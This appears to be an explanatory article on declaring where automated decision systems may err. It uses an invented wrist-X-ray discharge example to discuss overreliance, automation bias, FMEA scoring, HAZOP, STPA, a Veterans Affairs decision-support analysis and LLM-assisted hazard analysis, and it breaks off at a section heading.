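# Declaring failure modes alongside recommended actions in automated decision systems

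## What is a declared failure mode, and how could it improve a decision?

An automated decision system is software that takes in data about a case and recommends an action, such as granting a benefit, rejecting a job applicant, or sending a patient home. In many settings a person still makes the final decision. A declared failure mode is a statement, given with the recommendation, of where or how it may be wrong. Engineers have long kept lists of the ways machines fail, but showing parts of such a list to the person who acts on an AI system's output is a newer idea.

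The people in that position often cannot check the output for themselves. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) uses the term epistemic dependence for cases where it is difficult for a user to verify a system's outputs independently. One of its examples is a recruiter who receives a suitability score for each job candidate. The recruiter could watch the recorded interview instead, but seldom has the time. Knowing that the scores are usually sound doesn't help much, because this candidate's score could still be wrong.

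Suppose an emergency department uses a system that reads X-rays of injured wrists and recommends discharge when it finds no fracture. This example and all its numbers are invented. The recommendation is the action that the system proposes. The overseer is the person who can accept, change or reject it, here the radiologist on duty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Its definition includes the developer who retrains a system after its accuracy has drifted and the compliance officer who can order the retraining. Declarations may reach those people too, but the radiologist has to make a decision while a patient waits.

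Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". Its examples include a valve that does not open and a software timer that runs out too early. For the wrist system, "overlooks fractures under a plaster cast" describes a failure mode, but "wrong in one case out of ten" does not, because it gives only the rate of failure.

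### Three kinds of declaration

The hospital could show the radiologist three different messages. One is a general warning, such as "This system can miss fractures." This is true for every patient, so it doesn't help the radiologist identify which patients are at higher risk of a missed fracture.

A subgroup declaration names a class of cases in which the system is wrong more often, for example, "For wrists in plaster, half of this system's discharge recommendations are wrong." Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such messages behaviour descriptions. One of their examples is a spam filter whose users learn that it wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

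A case declaration applies to a single recommendation, for example, "Discharge the patient. The cast hides the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, and a break there would not show on this image." The radiologist then knows where to look and has a reason to order another view.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp classify such information differently, using a distinction from the philosophy of knowledge. A defeater is information that weakens the case for believing a claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support that the system's output gives the claim, while a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the claim is false. For example, H could be the claim "this patient can safely go home", E the system's recommendation and D the new information. D rebuts if it lowers the probability of H both by itself and in combination with E. D undercuts if it reduces the ratio p(E | H) /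 p(E | not H), which makes the recommendation weaker evidence for H.

Their main example is the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the ship's identification system, which then picked up a military plane parked at a nearby base. A message about the forgotten reset would have undercut the "military" tag. The ship's log of commercial flights listed Flight 655 and so rebutted the tag, but the crew missed the entry. On the hospital's screen, the message about plaster casts undercuts the system's answer because it gives no sign of whether this particular wrist is broken. A note that the nurse found tenderness over the scaphoid would rebut the answer. The difference matters to the radiologist because an undercutting message removes one answer without supplying another.

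Declaring a failure mode lets people work with an imperfect system while a known weakness remains. Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers often can't repair such a weakness right away. They can't patch a neural network line by line, and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find. Practitioners in earlier interview studies also described fixing one problem only to see the model fail somewhere unrelated.

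### Confidence scores, explanations and abstentions

Several other things can accompany a recommendation, or replace it, and readers easily take them for declarations.

A confidence score such as "discharge, 92%" conveys a degree of doubt but gives the radiologist nothing specific to look for. Its value also depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which can be poor. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reported similar confidence for its correct and incorrect answers. The boundary between a confidence score and a case declaration is not sharp, however. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count a low score as an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the support for a conclusion, and a case declaration could be described as a low score plus an account of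 what may have gone wrong.

Cabrera and colleagues distinguish explanations, which concern why a system produced an output, from behaviour descriptions, which concern the patterns its outputs follow. A saliency map, one kind of explanation, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine a classifier that labels a video "cat" mainly because of pixels showing grass. The user has to notice the grass and infer that there is good reason to doubt the label, whereas a declaration states the doubt outright.

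A system that abstains gives no recommendation in cases it classifies as too uncertain. This corresponds to what Gaube and colleagues call handover, in which a person takes over at the boundary of the system's competence. A system that declares a failure mode still shows its recommendation. This helps when the recommendation is right, but it is also a hazard because a recommendation can sway people who have been told to doubt it.

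### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation.

Researchers do not all count these errors the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats any acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only where the person's initial decision was correct and they gave it up for the AI's wrong one. On this narrower definition, a radiologist who would have sent the patient home anyway has not overrelied. If a radiologist who is right 70% of the time unaided accepts ten wrong recommendations to send injured patients home, that is ten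 cases of overreliance on the wide definition and about seven on the narrow one. The wide definition fits the hospital's concerns better, because all ten patients were wrongly sent home, whatever the radiologist first decided.

Automation bias is the best-known route to overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching attentively for information. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. A mistaken discharge recommendation can lead to both at once. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, and a discharge recommendation is effectively that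 advice.

Wrong advice can have a very large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the product, so these figures measure how readers respond to what they believe is AI advice and may not carry over to a hospital.

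Other designs yield smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points where it was incorrect, or by 9.6 among students. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, names automation bias as something overseers must be able to remain aware of.

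### When a declaration adds correct decisions

Take a declared group of n cases. If the overseer accepts every recommendation in it, the number of correct decisions is n times the system's accuracy in that group. If the overseer sets the recommendations aside and decides alone, it is n times the overseer's accuracy there. So the change is

n × (overseer's accuracy there − system's accuracy there).

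The formula is a simple case of a more general one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) adds the algorithm's error on the cases it handles to the human error on the cases people handle. Moving a set of cases from the algorithm to people then changes the total by the human error minus the algorithm's error, summed over those cases. The change depends only on each party's accuracy on the cases that move, not on its overall accuracy.

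In the wrist example, the system recommends discharge for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them; the other ten have fractures. Sixteen of the 100 wrists are in plaster, and those 16 account for eight of the ten errors, so the system's accuracy is 50% for wrists in plaster and about 98% (82 of 84) for the rest. The radiologist, deciding alone, is right 70% of the time in both groups.

| What the radiologist does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
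|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 90 |
| Decides alone on the 16 wrists in plaster, accepts the rest | 93.2 |
| Decides alone on all 100 | 70 |
| Decides alone on 16 of the other 84, accepts the rest | about 85.6 |
| Decides alone on 25 wrists picked at random, accepts the rest | 85 |

The radiologist is much less accurate than the system overall but still adds 3.2 correct decisions, 16 × (0.7 − 0.5), by stepping in where the system is weakest. The same effort spent on the wrong group loses about 4.4 correct decisions. A declaration that names the wrong group is therefore worse than no declaration if the radiologist believes it.

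The last row shows roughly what a general warning can achieve if it makes the radiologist more suspicious but no better at telling which recommendations to doubt. For every five recommendations set aside at random, the radiologist makes one fewer correct decision. A general warning can do better only if the radiologist already has some idea which recommendations are doubtful.

That row also shows that declaring a failure mode can improve decisions outside it. Of 25 wrists picked at random, about 21 are not in plaster, and the system is nearly always right about those. Suppose that the hospital now declares the plaster group and the radiologist therefore trusts the system on all other wrists. Accepting the system's recommendations for those 21 wrists, instead of deciding alone, adds about 5.8 correct decisions. Deciding alone on the 12 wrists in plaster for which the radiologist had previously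 accepted the recommendation adds another 2.4. The total rises from 85 to 93.2, and most of the improvement comes from accepting good recommendations. Cabrera and colleagues saw both effects in their experiments, but the increase in reliance outside the failure mode was more consistent.

How narrowly the group is declared also matters, because a declaration helps only if the system's error rate in the group exceeds the overseer's, which is 30% in this example. Had the hospital declared a looser group of 40 patients containing the same eight errors, the system would be right on 80% of them, and the radiologist would make four fewer correct decisions by stepping in. With eight errors, the declaration helps only if the group has at most 26 patients. The same condition applies to case declarations. Flags on exactly the ten wrong recommendations would bring the total to 97, but a system that could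 identify those ten would have no reason to recommend discharge for them. Real flags will also fall on sound recommendations, and if more than 70% of the flagged cases are sound, flagging no longer improves the total.

Raghu and colleagues also consider time, which the formula leaves out. A radiologist with time for 100 readings who needs to make only 16 can spend six times as long on each, or bring in colleagues. In their study of eye photographs for signs of diabetic disease, the error rate was about 5.5% for doctors, about 4% for the algorithm, and about 3.5% with the best division of images between them. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but had a much higher error rate than its average on a small set, so doctors could spend the time saved on the difficult images.

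Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equal, which a hospital would not do. Suppose the radiologist is right 70% of the time for broken and unbroken wrists alike. If she decides alone on the plaster group, missed fractures fall from 10 to 4.4, and only 2.4 healthy patients are kept needlessly. If she decides alone on all 100 patients, missed fractures fall to three, but 27 healthy patients are kept. On these numbers, a hospital that considers one missed fracture worse than about 18 needless stays should ignore both the declaration and the system.

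### Where the overseer does no better

A declaration cannot help in this way where the overseer is no more accurate than the system. If plaster obscures the image as much for people as for software, and the radiologist's accuracy in that group is 50%, the gain of 3.2 correct decisions falls to zero. If the radiologist's accuracy is 40%, the declaration leads to 1.6 fewer correct decisions.

This is a serious worry, because the cases that defeat a system are often hard for people as well. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions under which people and models together beat either one alone. Accuracy does not guarantee this gain, which depends heavily on how much their errors overlap, and current models did not naturally meet the conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for any given model,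 the best way to divide cases is to hand people those where the model's loss exceeds the human's by a large enough margin. A developer who tests only the system cannot make that comparison, because it also requires measuring the human's loss.

The condition failed in a study by Xu and colleagues. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working alone. Handing the 122 such questions in the test set to people would have meant about 11 fewer correct answers. A majority vote of the participants beat the model on only one of the nine sources of questions, by less than two percentage points.

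On 8.9% of the individual questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so there was still some room for gain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a larger share, 12.7% of 3,957 items, when committees of people answered without assistance. Perfect selection between the model's and the committees' answers would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the methods the researchers tried did not consistently achieve this gain. Radiologists reading wrists know their task far better than online recruits know graduate-level physics, so these figures are not conclusive for a hospital. But they do make it unsafe to assume that the overseer is more accurate than the system just because the system is struggling.

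The full gain of 3.2 correct decisions over plain acceptance depends on the radiologist judging the wrist as if they had not seen the recommendation to discharge. In the mammogram experiment, moderately experienced readers were right 81.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 24.8% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the radiologist would get about 8.5 of the 16 cases in the plaster group right, because eight of the recommendations are sound and eight are mistaken. The gain over plain acceptance would then be only 0.5. The readers in the experiment had no declaration to warn them, and one might have helped.

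## How do safety engineers find and record failure modes?

A hospital can declare only the weaknesses that somebody has found. Engineers call the organised search for them hazard analysis, and in most safety-critical industries they do it before a system goes into use. Two of the main methods work in opposite directions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with a single part or step and work up to the harm it could cause, while in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the harm and work down to the decisions that could lead to it.

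### Filling in an FMEA

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table with one row for each failure mode. The method is common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the hospital version. A team from several professions picks a high-risk process, draws it as a flow chart, lists the possible failures at each step with their causes and effects, scores each failure and recommends changes.

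Safety engineers can find failures by listing a system's functions and negating each one. In *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, Kornek and Bert (2024) did this for 112 radiotherapy functions, such as choosing the correct algorithm for calculating doses. If a planner chooses the wrong algorithm (the cause), the plan can underestimate the dose to healthy organs (the failure mode), and the patient may suffer side effects (the effect). One function of the wrist system is to recommend discharge only for patients without a fracture. Its negation, "recommends discharge for a patient with a fracture", is too broad to act on, so a team would divide it by circumstance.

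The row below covers fractures under plaster. Its columns are a shortened version of a worksheet in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (Elahi, 2022), and all its entries come from the invented example.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Recommend discharge only when the wrist is not broken |
| Failure mode | Recommends discharge when a plaster cast hides a fracture |
| Effect | Patient goes home untreated; the bone may not heal and may need surgery |
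| Cause | Too few X-rays of wrists in plaster in the training data |
| Existing control | A radiologist reads every X-ray |
| Severity | 6 |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Detection | 9 |
| Action | Warn the radiologist about wrists in plaster and suggest another view |

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and higher is worse, so a 10 for detection means the failure will probably go unnoticed. The occurrence and detection ratings here follow the scales in Kornek and Bert's department. If the hospital gets 100 discharge recommendations every eight weeks, the eight fractures that the system misses under plaster come to one a week, which is a 6 for occurrence. The radiologist working alone misses 30% of fractures, which falls between 8 (20% unnoticed) and 9 (50%) on the detection scale, so a cautious team would enter 9.

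Even a rating of 9 may be too low, because the recommendation can sway the radiologist. The moderately experienced mammogram readers were 24.8% accurate after a wrong suggestion. At that accuracy, a radiologist would miss about three in four errors, and the team would enter 10. Any FMEA that lists "a person checks the output" as a control has this problem, because the output influences the person checking it.

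A failure mode table can run to hundreds of rows. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* lists 264 failure modes in the use of a machine that combines radiotherapy with magnetic resonance imaging, and the team discussed remedies for 82 of them. Many analyses never start. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. The participants had no time for seven of the others. The work continues after launch. The Right Decision Service's *Assess and mitigate risk*, a Scottish guide for makers of health decision support tools, advises them to keep updating their hazard log while the tool is live, since upgrades and wider use can bring new risks.

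### The risk priority number and its replacement

A team with 264 failure modes needs to decide which to tackle first. Traditionally it multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The plaster row has an RPN of 6 × 6 × 9 = 324. Elahi's worksheet has a second set of ratings for after the team has acted, and an on-screen warning can improve only the detection rating. A missed fracture is just as serious with the warning, and the system misses fractures just as often, but the radiologist may catch more of them. If the warning lowered the detection rating from 9 to 6, the RPN would fall to 216.

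Multiplying the ratings can give very different failures the same score. Suppose the hospital's software occasionally attaches a recommendation to the wrong patient's X-ray, which the team rates 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection. It also sends some healthy patients for a needless second X-ray, which the team rates 4, 6 and 6. Both failures score 144, although the first could leave someone with a permanent injury and the second takes up a patient's afternoon. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 18 give 144, with severities from 2 to 9.

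Shebl and colleagues explain that multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product, called the risk priority number (RPN), has no clear meaning. The multiplication can produce only 120 different values, leaving 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 empty. Small disagreements about a rating can also have large effects. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN when the other two ratings are both 8, but only 24 when they are 3 and 8.

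Engineers knew the RPN could be misleading. Quality Digest, a trade publication, compares a failure that could kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) with a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10), both of which score 240. Under the older automotive rules, a severity of 9 or 10 required attention regardless of the RPN. That rule protects against the most severe failures but doesn't separate the two failures that score 144.

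Newer automotive practice replaces the RPN with action priority. The method comes from a 2019 handbook by two industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the VDA in Germany. SAE International added it to its own FMEA standard in 2021. The team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Kornek and Bert describe the result as a high, medium or low priority, meaning that the team must, should or can take action, respectively. The table assigns 318 of the 1,000 combinations of ratings to high, 214 to medium and 468 to low.

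Kornek and Bert also propose a version for radiotherapy that multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The weights must sum to 3, with severity weighted at least as heavily as occurrence, and occurrence at least as heavily as detection. With illustrative weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the mixed-up X-rays score 18 and the needless second X-rays score 15, so they now fall on different sides of 15.5, the general threshold for medium priority. But adding ordinal ratings is no better justified than multiplying them, and a look-up table avoids the arithmetic.

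In the simulations, the automotive table required 1.7 additional corrective actions per failure mode, compared with 3.6 for the RPN. The shorter list is an improvement only if the omitted actions would have done little good.

The change affects how much credit a declaration earns. Halving the detection rating lowers the RPN as much as halving the occurrence rating, so a hospital could take equal credit for warning about wrists in plaster and for retraining the system to read them. Action priority usually gives more credit for prevention. Some departments still use the RPN. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* reviewed failure modes that scored 100 or more. At that threshold, a life-threatening failure rated 9, 2 and 5 would not be reviewed because it scores 90, but a mild one rated 4, 5 and 5 would be because it scores 100.

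### HAZOP guide words

Teams can overlook failures because nothing prompts them to consider them. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry, provides those prompts. The team takes each flow in a system, such as liquid through a pipe, and combines it with guide words like "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "other than" and "late".

In the wrist system, one flow carries the recommendation to the radiologist's screen. For this flow, "late" could mean that the recommendation arrives after the patient has left, and "other than" could mean that it belongs to another patient. "Part of" could mean that the word "discharge" appears without the note about the cast. This last failure is in the declaration itself, and a team that thinks of declarations only as safety measures could easily miss it.

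### STPA and harm without a broken part

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out the steps of STPA in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*. Analysts first name the losses that matter, such as injury to a patient, and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the wrist system, one hazard would be a patient with a fracture leaving without treatment.

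They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Here the radiologist controls the patient's treatment, the software influences the radiologist, and an IT team controls the software. Feedback includes the X-ray and, ideally, reports of patients who return a week later with a fracture that everyone missed. A missing feedback arrow is often itself a finding. For example, if nobody tells the IT team about those returning patients, the team cannot learn that plaster is a problem.

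Next, the analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the wrist system |
|---|---|
| Someone does not take the action | The radiologist does not order another view when a cast hides the bone |
| Someone takes the action | The radiologist discharges a patient when the wrist is broken |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The radiologist discharges a patient before the nurse's notes reach the record |
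| A continuous action stops too soon or goes on too long | The IT team stops monitoring the system while errors after an update are still rising |

Every entry lists a controller, a type, an action and a context. The context is the most useful part for anyone writing a declaration. Discharging patients is routine, for example, and the radiologist learns when to be careful only from the context, "when a cast hides the bone." Engineers finish by writing the loss scenarios, which explain why the unsafe action might happen. The cause can lie in the controller's reasoning, the feedback, the path from command to action, or the process under control.

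This procedure can reveal harm that occurs even when every part works as intended. Suppose the nurse types "tender over the scaphoid" into a notes field. The system is designed to read only images, and it correctly reports that no break is visible. Hospital policy gives the radiologist 30 seconds to review an image with a discharge recommendation, and the reading screen does not display the nurse's notes. The radiologist follows the policy, and the patient goes home with a broken wrist.

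Thomas and colleagues found a real case of this kind at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where a software rule automatically updates the weight used to calculate drug doses whenever staff weigh a patient. Staff on hospital wards value the rule because doctors often forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. An update after a routine appointment makes their treatment plans inaccurate, and staff have to review the plans by hand. The rule works as intended, but it causes problems because the two departments need different things from it.

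Leveson, Thomas and colleagues conclude in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* that safety and reliability are separate properties. A badly designed system can be perfectly reliable and unsafe if it consistently fails to pass allergy information to the pharmacist. An FMEA team could still find such problems if it defined functions broadly enough. Elahi's glossary allows for this because it describes a failure as an inability to achieve a purpose, possibly with no fault in any part. But the "failure mode" column steers a team towards things that stop working, so the team could overlook a problem like the weight rule, which was still working.

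### What the Veterans Affairs analysis found

The VA runs the largest integrated health system in the United States. Its decision support software checks patients' records against about 4,000 rules and shows alerts and guidance to clinicians. Three or four people manage those rules. Thomas and colleagues, most of them at MIT, interviewed experts on the system and published their System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of it in September 2025. To finish within their contract, they concentrated on clinicians, the health IT team, the electronic record and the decision support software on the Oracle Millennium platform.

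The main text has a consolidated list of 13 unsafe control actions.

| Controller | Number listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health IT team | 7 | Does not fix a broken rule |
| Decision support software | 1 | Does not generate an alert when the servers are overloaded |
| Clinicians | 4 | Enter data in a form that cannot trigger the necessary alerts |
| Clinical council | 1 | Does not request a new rule when guidelines have changed |

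Only one of the 13 is an action by the software. This is partly because of where the analysts chose to look, but the scenarios behind the list show why they looked there. A rule can stay broken for a long time because the IT team learns of faults mainly through tickets that clinicians choose to submit. Detailed logs disappear after 30 days. A clinician may type a drug into a free-text box without knowing that the rules cannot process it, so no alert about a dangerous combination appears.

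Failures caused by the overloaded servers are especially hard to declare. The software skips its checks and shows nothing, which is also what the clinician sees when the checks find no problem. A message such as "drug checks did not finish" would help, but the software cannot produce one because it has no data about its own slowdown.

The analysis led to five recommendations. The VA should formally assign someone to own the rules and watch for new guidelines, ineffective rules and unintended consequences. It should carry out or require hazard and human factors analyses before problems reach patients. It should fix communication with the vendor, which supplies about a third of the rules, because the VA is several versions behind on some of them. It should employ enough people to monitor the rules as well as answer tickets. Investigators of adverse events should check whether a rule contributed.

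Under the first recommendation, the analysts note that staff already record the purpose and reasoning behind each rule when they approve it, and praise this because many organisations struggle to do it. But the record isn't linked to the live rule, so someone who later wonders whether the rule suits a particular patient can't easily look it up. A hospital can therefore know about a limitation without declaring it.

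The analysis does not measure how much harm these changes would prevent, and its authors say that their lists are not exhaustive. Leveson and Thomas, two of its authors, also wrote the handbook on STPA, so the demonstration comes from advocates of the method. It is still persuasive about what was missing, because the problems are concrete and anyone with access to the VA's logs and staffing records could confirm most of them.

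### Hazard contribution modes for learned components

The rules at the VA have a written purpose, at least in principle, but the behaviour of a machine-learning component is often much harder to specify. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that developers may turn to machine learning because nobody can write down the correct behaviour. It is then difficult to say what counts as a failure, which an FMEA needs as its starting point.

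Smith and colleagues propose looking instead at how a component's outputs can contribute to a hazard, whether or not they count as failures. They compare each output with three separate limits: how close to the truth it must be to count as accurate, what the requirements allow, and what is safe. An output can therefore be unsafe even when it is accurate, or harmless when it is not. They also consider whether the behaviour matches what developers saw when they validated the model. Together, these two parts of the scheme give four hazard contribution modes.

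| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Example for the wrist system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly locates lane markings that roadworks have made obsolete | Correctly finds no fracture in an X-ray from before the fall |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make lane edges seem farther away than they are | Misses hairline cracks on dim images |
| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft avoids a collision by banking left, normally a good move, where the rules require a right turn | Correctly finds no fracture in a wrist that is dangerously infected |
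| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Misses a fracture under a new kind of cast |

The "accurate" rows are the scheme's main addition, because a developer who tests only for accuracy would count both of those wrist readings as successes. The scheme is meant for use alongside FMEA. It is supported by illustrative examples, and there is no evidence yet that teams who use it find more hazards.

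A declaration can also cover only expected problems. For these, Smith and colleagues mainly suggest prevention through better training data and testing. For unexpected problems, they rely more on monitors that detect trouble during use and on ways to recover. A hospital can write a subgroup declaration about dim images in advance, but not about a cast that nobody has thought of. Once somebody has traced a few missed fractures to the new cast, the problem is expected and the hospital can declare it.

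### How complete are the lists?

In an unusually direct test of FMEA, Shebl and colleagues had two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams identified the same main steps. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also rated failures so differently that they would have set different priorities.

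A method from ecology gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If all failures were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, each team found about 17 of every 50 failures, or 34%. The total would then be about 147, of which the two lists together contain 83, or 56%. The real total could well be higher, because obvious failures tend to appear on both lists and make them look more complete than they are. It could also be lower if the teams described some of the same failures too differently for anyone to match them.

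The hospitals' own incident reports support this. Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. With so few incidents, the closeness of the two percentages may be luck. The nine unforeseen incidents are more informative. Seven were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure in the database, and neither team had listed them. Kornek and Bert also deliberately left errors of omission out of their radiotherapy template, because they assumed that staff carry out every step. In STPA, "someone does not take the action" is the first type on the list, so an analyst would have to consider a missed dose explicitly.

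The teams also expected failures to be more frequent and more serious than the reports suggested. Shebl and colleagues think people imagining a failure may assume its worst effects, while people reporting one describe what happened. But staff don't report every failure, as the VA analysis also found, so the teams' frequency estimates may have been more accurate than the database.

Limited time makes the gaps worse. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, participants had little time for discussion and mostly identified common failures from routine practice. Those are the failures an experienced overseer is most likely to know already, so declaring them would add little.

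There is little evidence that hospitals should switch to STPA. Leveson and colleagues cite applications in areas from anaesthesia to pandemic response as proof that newer techniques work in healthcare. These applications can show that STPA finds real hazards, but not that an FMEA team with the same hours would have missed them. A fair test would have several teams apply both methods to the same system, then compare their lists with later incidents. It would also show whether two STPA teams agree with each other any better than the antibiotic teams did. Until such a test is done, the argument for STPA rests mostly on its logic, which is good for problems like the weight rule.

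When a hospital turns an incomplete list of failure modes into declarations, radiologists can miss errors they would otherwise have caught. If the hospital's analysis covered the wrist system's ten wrong discharges about as well as the antibiotic teams covered the incidents, it would declare the circumstances of six and miss those of the other four. A radiologist who had been independently checking a random quarter of all cases would have caught about 0.7 of those four fractures (a quarter of them, with 70% accuracy). If the radiologist now trusts the system wherever there is no declaration, they catch none. That loss is small compared with what a good declaration could gain on the other six, but it is larger the more carefully the radiologist was checking before.

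### Hazard analyses drafted with language models

A language model might help when people run out of time and ideas, since it can list many possible failures in minutes. The evidence so far comes from related tasks.

*Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared language models with seven human experts at classifying given samples in a preliminary security risk analysis. A general-purpose model classified 47% of the samples correctly in less than a minute, but the experts did better on every measure of accuracy. A model with further training on a small set of examples outperformed six of the seven experts and took less time. This result is encouraging for sorting risks that somebody has already described, but the antibiotic teams' main problem was that nobody had described the omitted doses.

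In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a language model wrote reports on engine faults in light aircraft, and the researchers measured how much of the known chain from cause to effect each report covered. Average coverage was 0.343 when the model worked without help and 0.706 when the researchers gave it an existing FMEA. They conclude that the model's own knowledge cannot systematically cover the specialised causes of engine faults. The reports diagnosed faults and were not hazard analyses, but the result suggests that a model may depend on having the FMEA that a hospital would want it to draft.

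Using a model also introduces hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that drafts STPAs with a language model. The tool's developers applied STPA to the tool itself and found that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, that the tool could send out a report with unresolved validation errors, and that a call to the model could go unrecorded. They turned such findings into 29 principles and tied each to a specific check in the software. These checks make it easier to trace how a draft was produced, but the draft can still omit an important failure mode.

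*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies building the most capable AI models name their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks. It suggests that companies without a structured method start by trying STPA on a narrow problem. According to the paper, someone with a background in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. Naming the method would help outsiders judge what a list of failure modes is likely to lack. For instance, if a company had assumed that every step in a process takes place, outsiders would know to ask about the steps that people skip.

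## Who must tell users about failure modes, and how much does telling them count for?

Makers usually keep lists of failure modes in their own files. Safety standards, legislation and occasionally courts determine whether any part of a list reaches the overseer. In Wisconsin, for example, a court ruling requires that a judge who receives a defendant's risk score also receive a written warning about it. The rules differ on whom the maker must tell and on whether telling people counts as making the product safer.

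### What the maker knows and what the hospital knows

The company that builds a component and the organisation that installs it each know things the other does not. The 61508 Association issues guidance on IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, including programmable ones. Its *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) describes four kinds of knowledge that go into choosing a component for a safety system. The examples in the table come from the invented wrist system.

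| Knowledge | Who usually has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the component fails, given an assumed use | Maker | Half of the discharge recommendations for wrists in plaster are wrong |
| The rest of the safety system | Hospital | The radiologist has 30 seconds for each image |
| The conditions of use | Hospital | Sixteen of every 100 patients arrive in plaster |
| The means to inspect, test and maintain it | Hospital | Nobody tells the IT team when a patient returns with a missed fracture |

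A hospital's knowledge of its own patients can change how it should interpret the maker's accuracy figures. The system is right 90% of the time when 16 of every 100 wrists are in plaster. Suppose a follow-up clinic buys the same system and 60 of its 100 patients are in plaster. If accuracy within each group stays the same, the system is right about 30 of those 60 and 39 of the other 40, or 69% overall. The radiologist, who is right 70% of the time, would do slightly better alone. A maker who advertised "90% accurate" would mislead the clinic even if the measurement was correct. Separate figures for the two groups would let each buyer work out the overall accuracy for its own patients.

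The 61508 Association points out that nobody can class a failure mode as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. A valve that sticks shut, for example, is safe on the fuel line of a burner but dangerous on the cooling line of a reactor. The danger of a missed wrist fracture likewise depends on the hospital that buys the system. It means a week's delay if the hospital X-rays every injured wrist again after a week, but could mean surgery if the hospital sends patients home with no follow-up.

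### Safety manuals under IEC 61508

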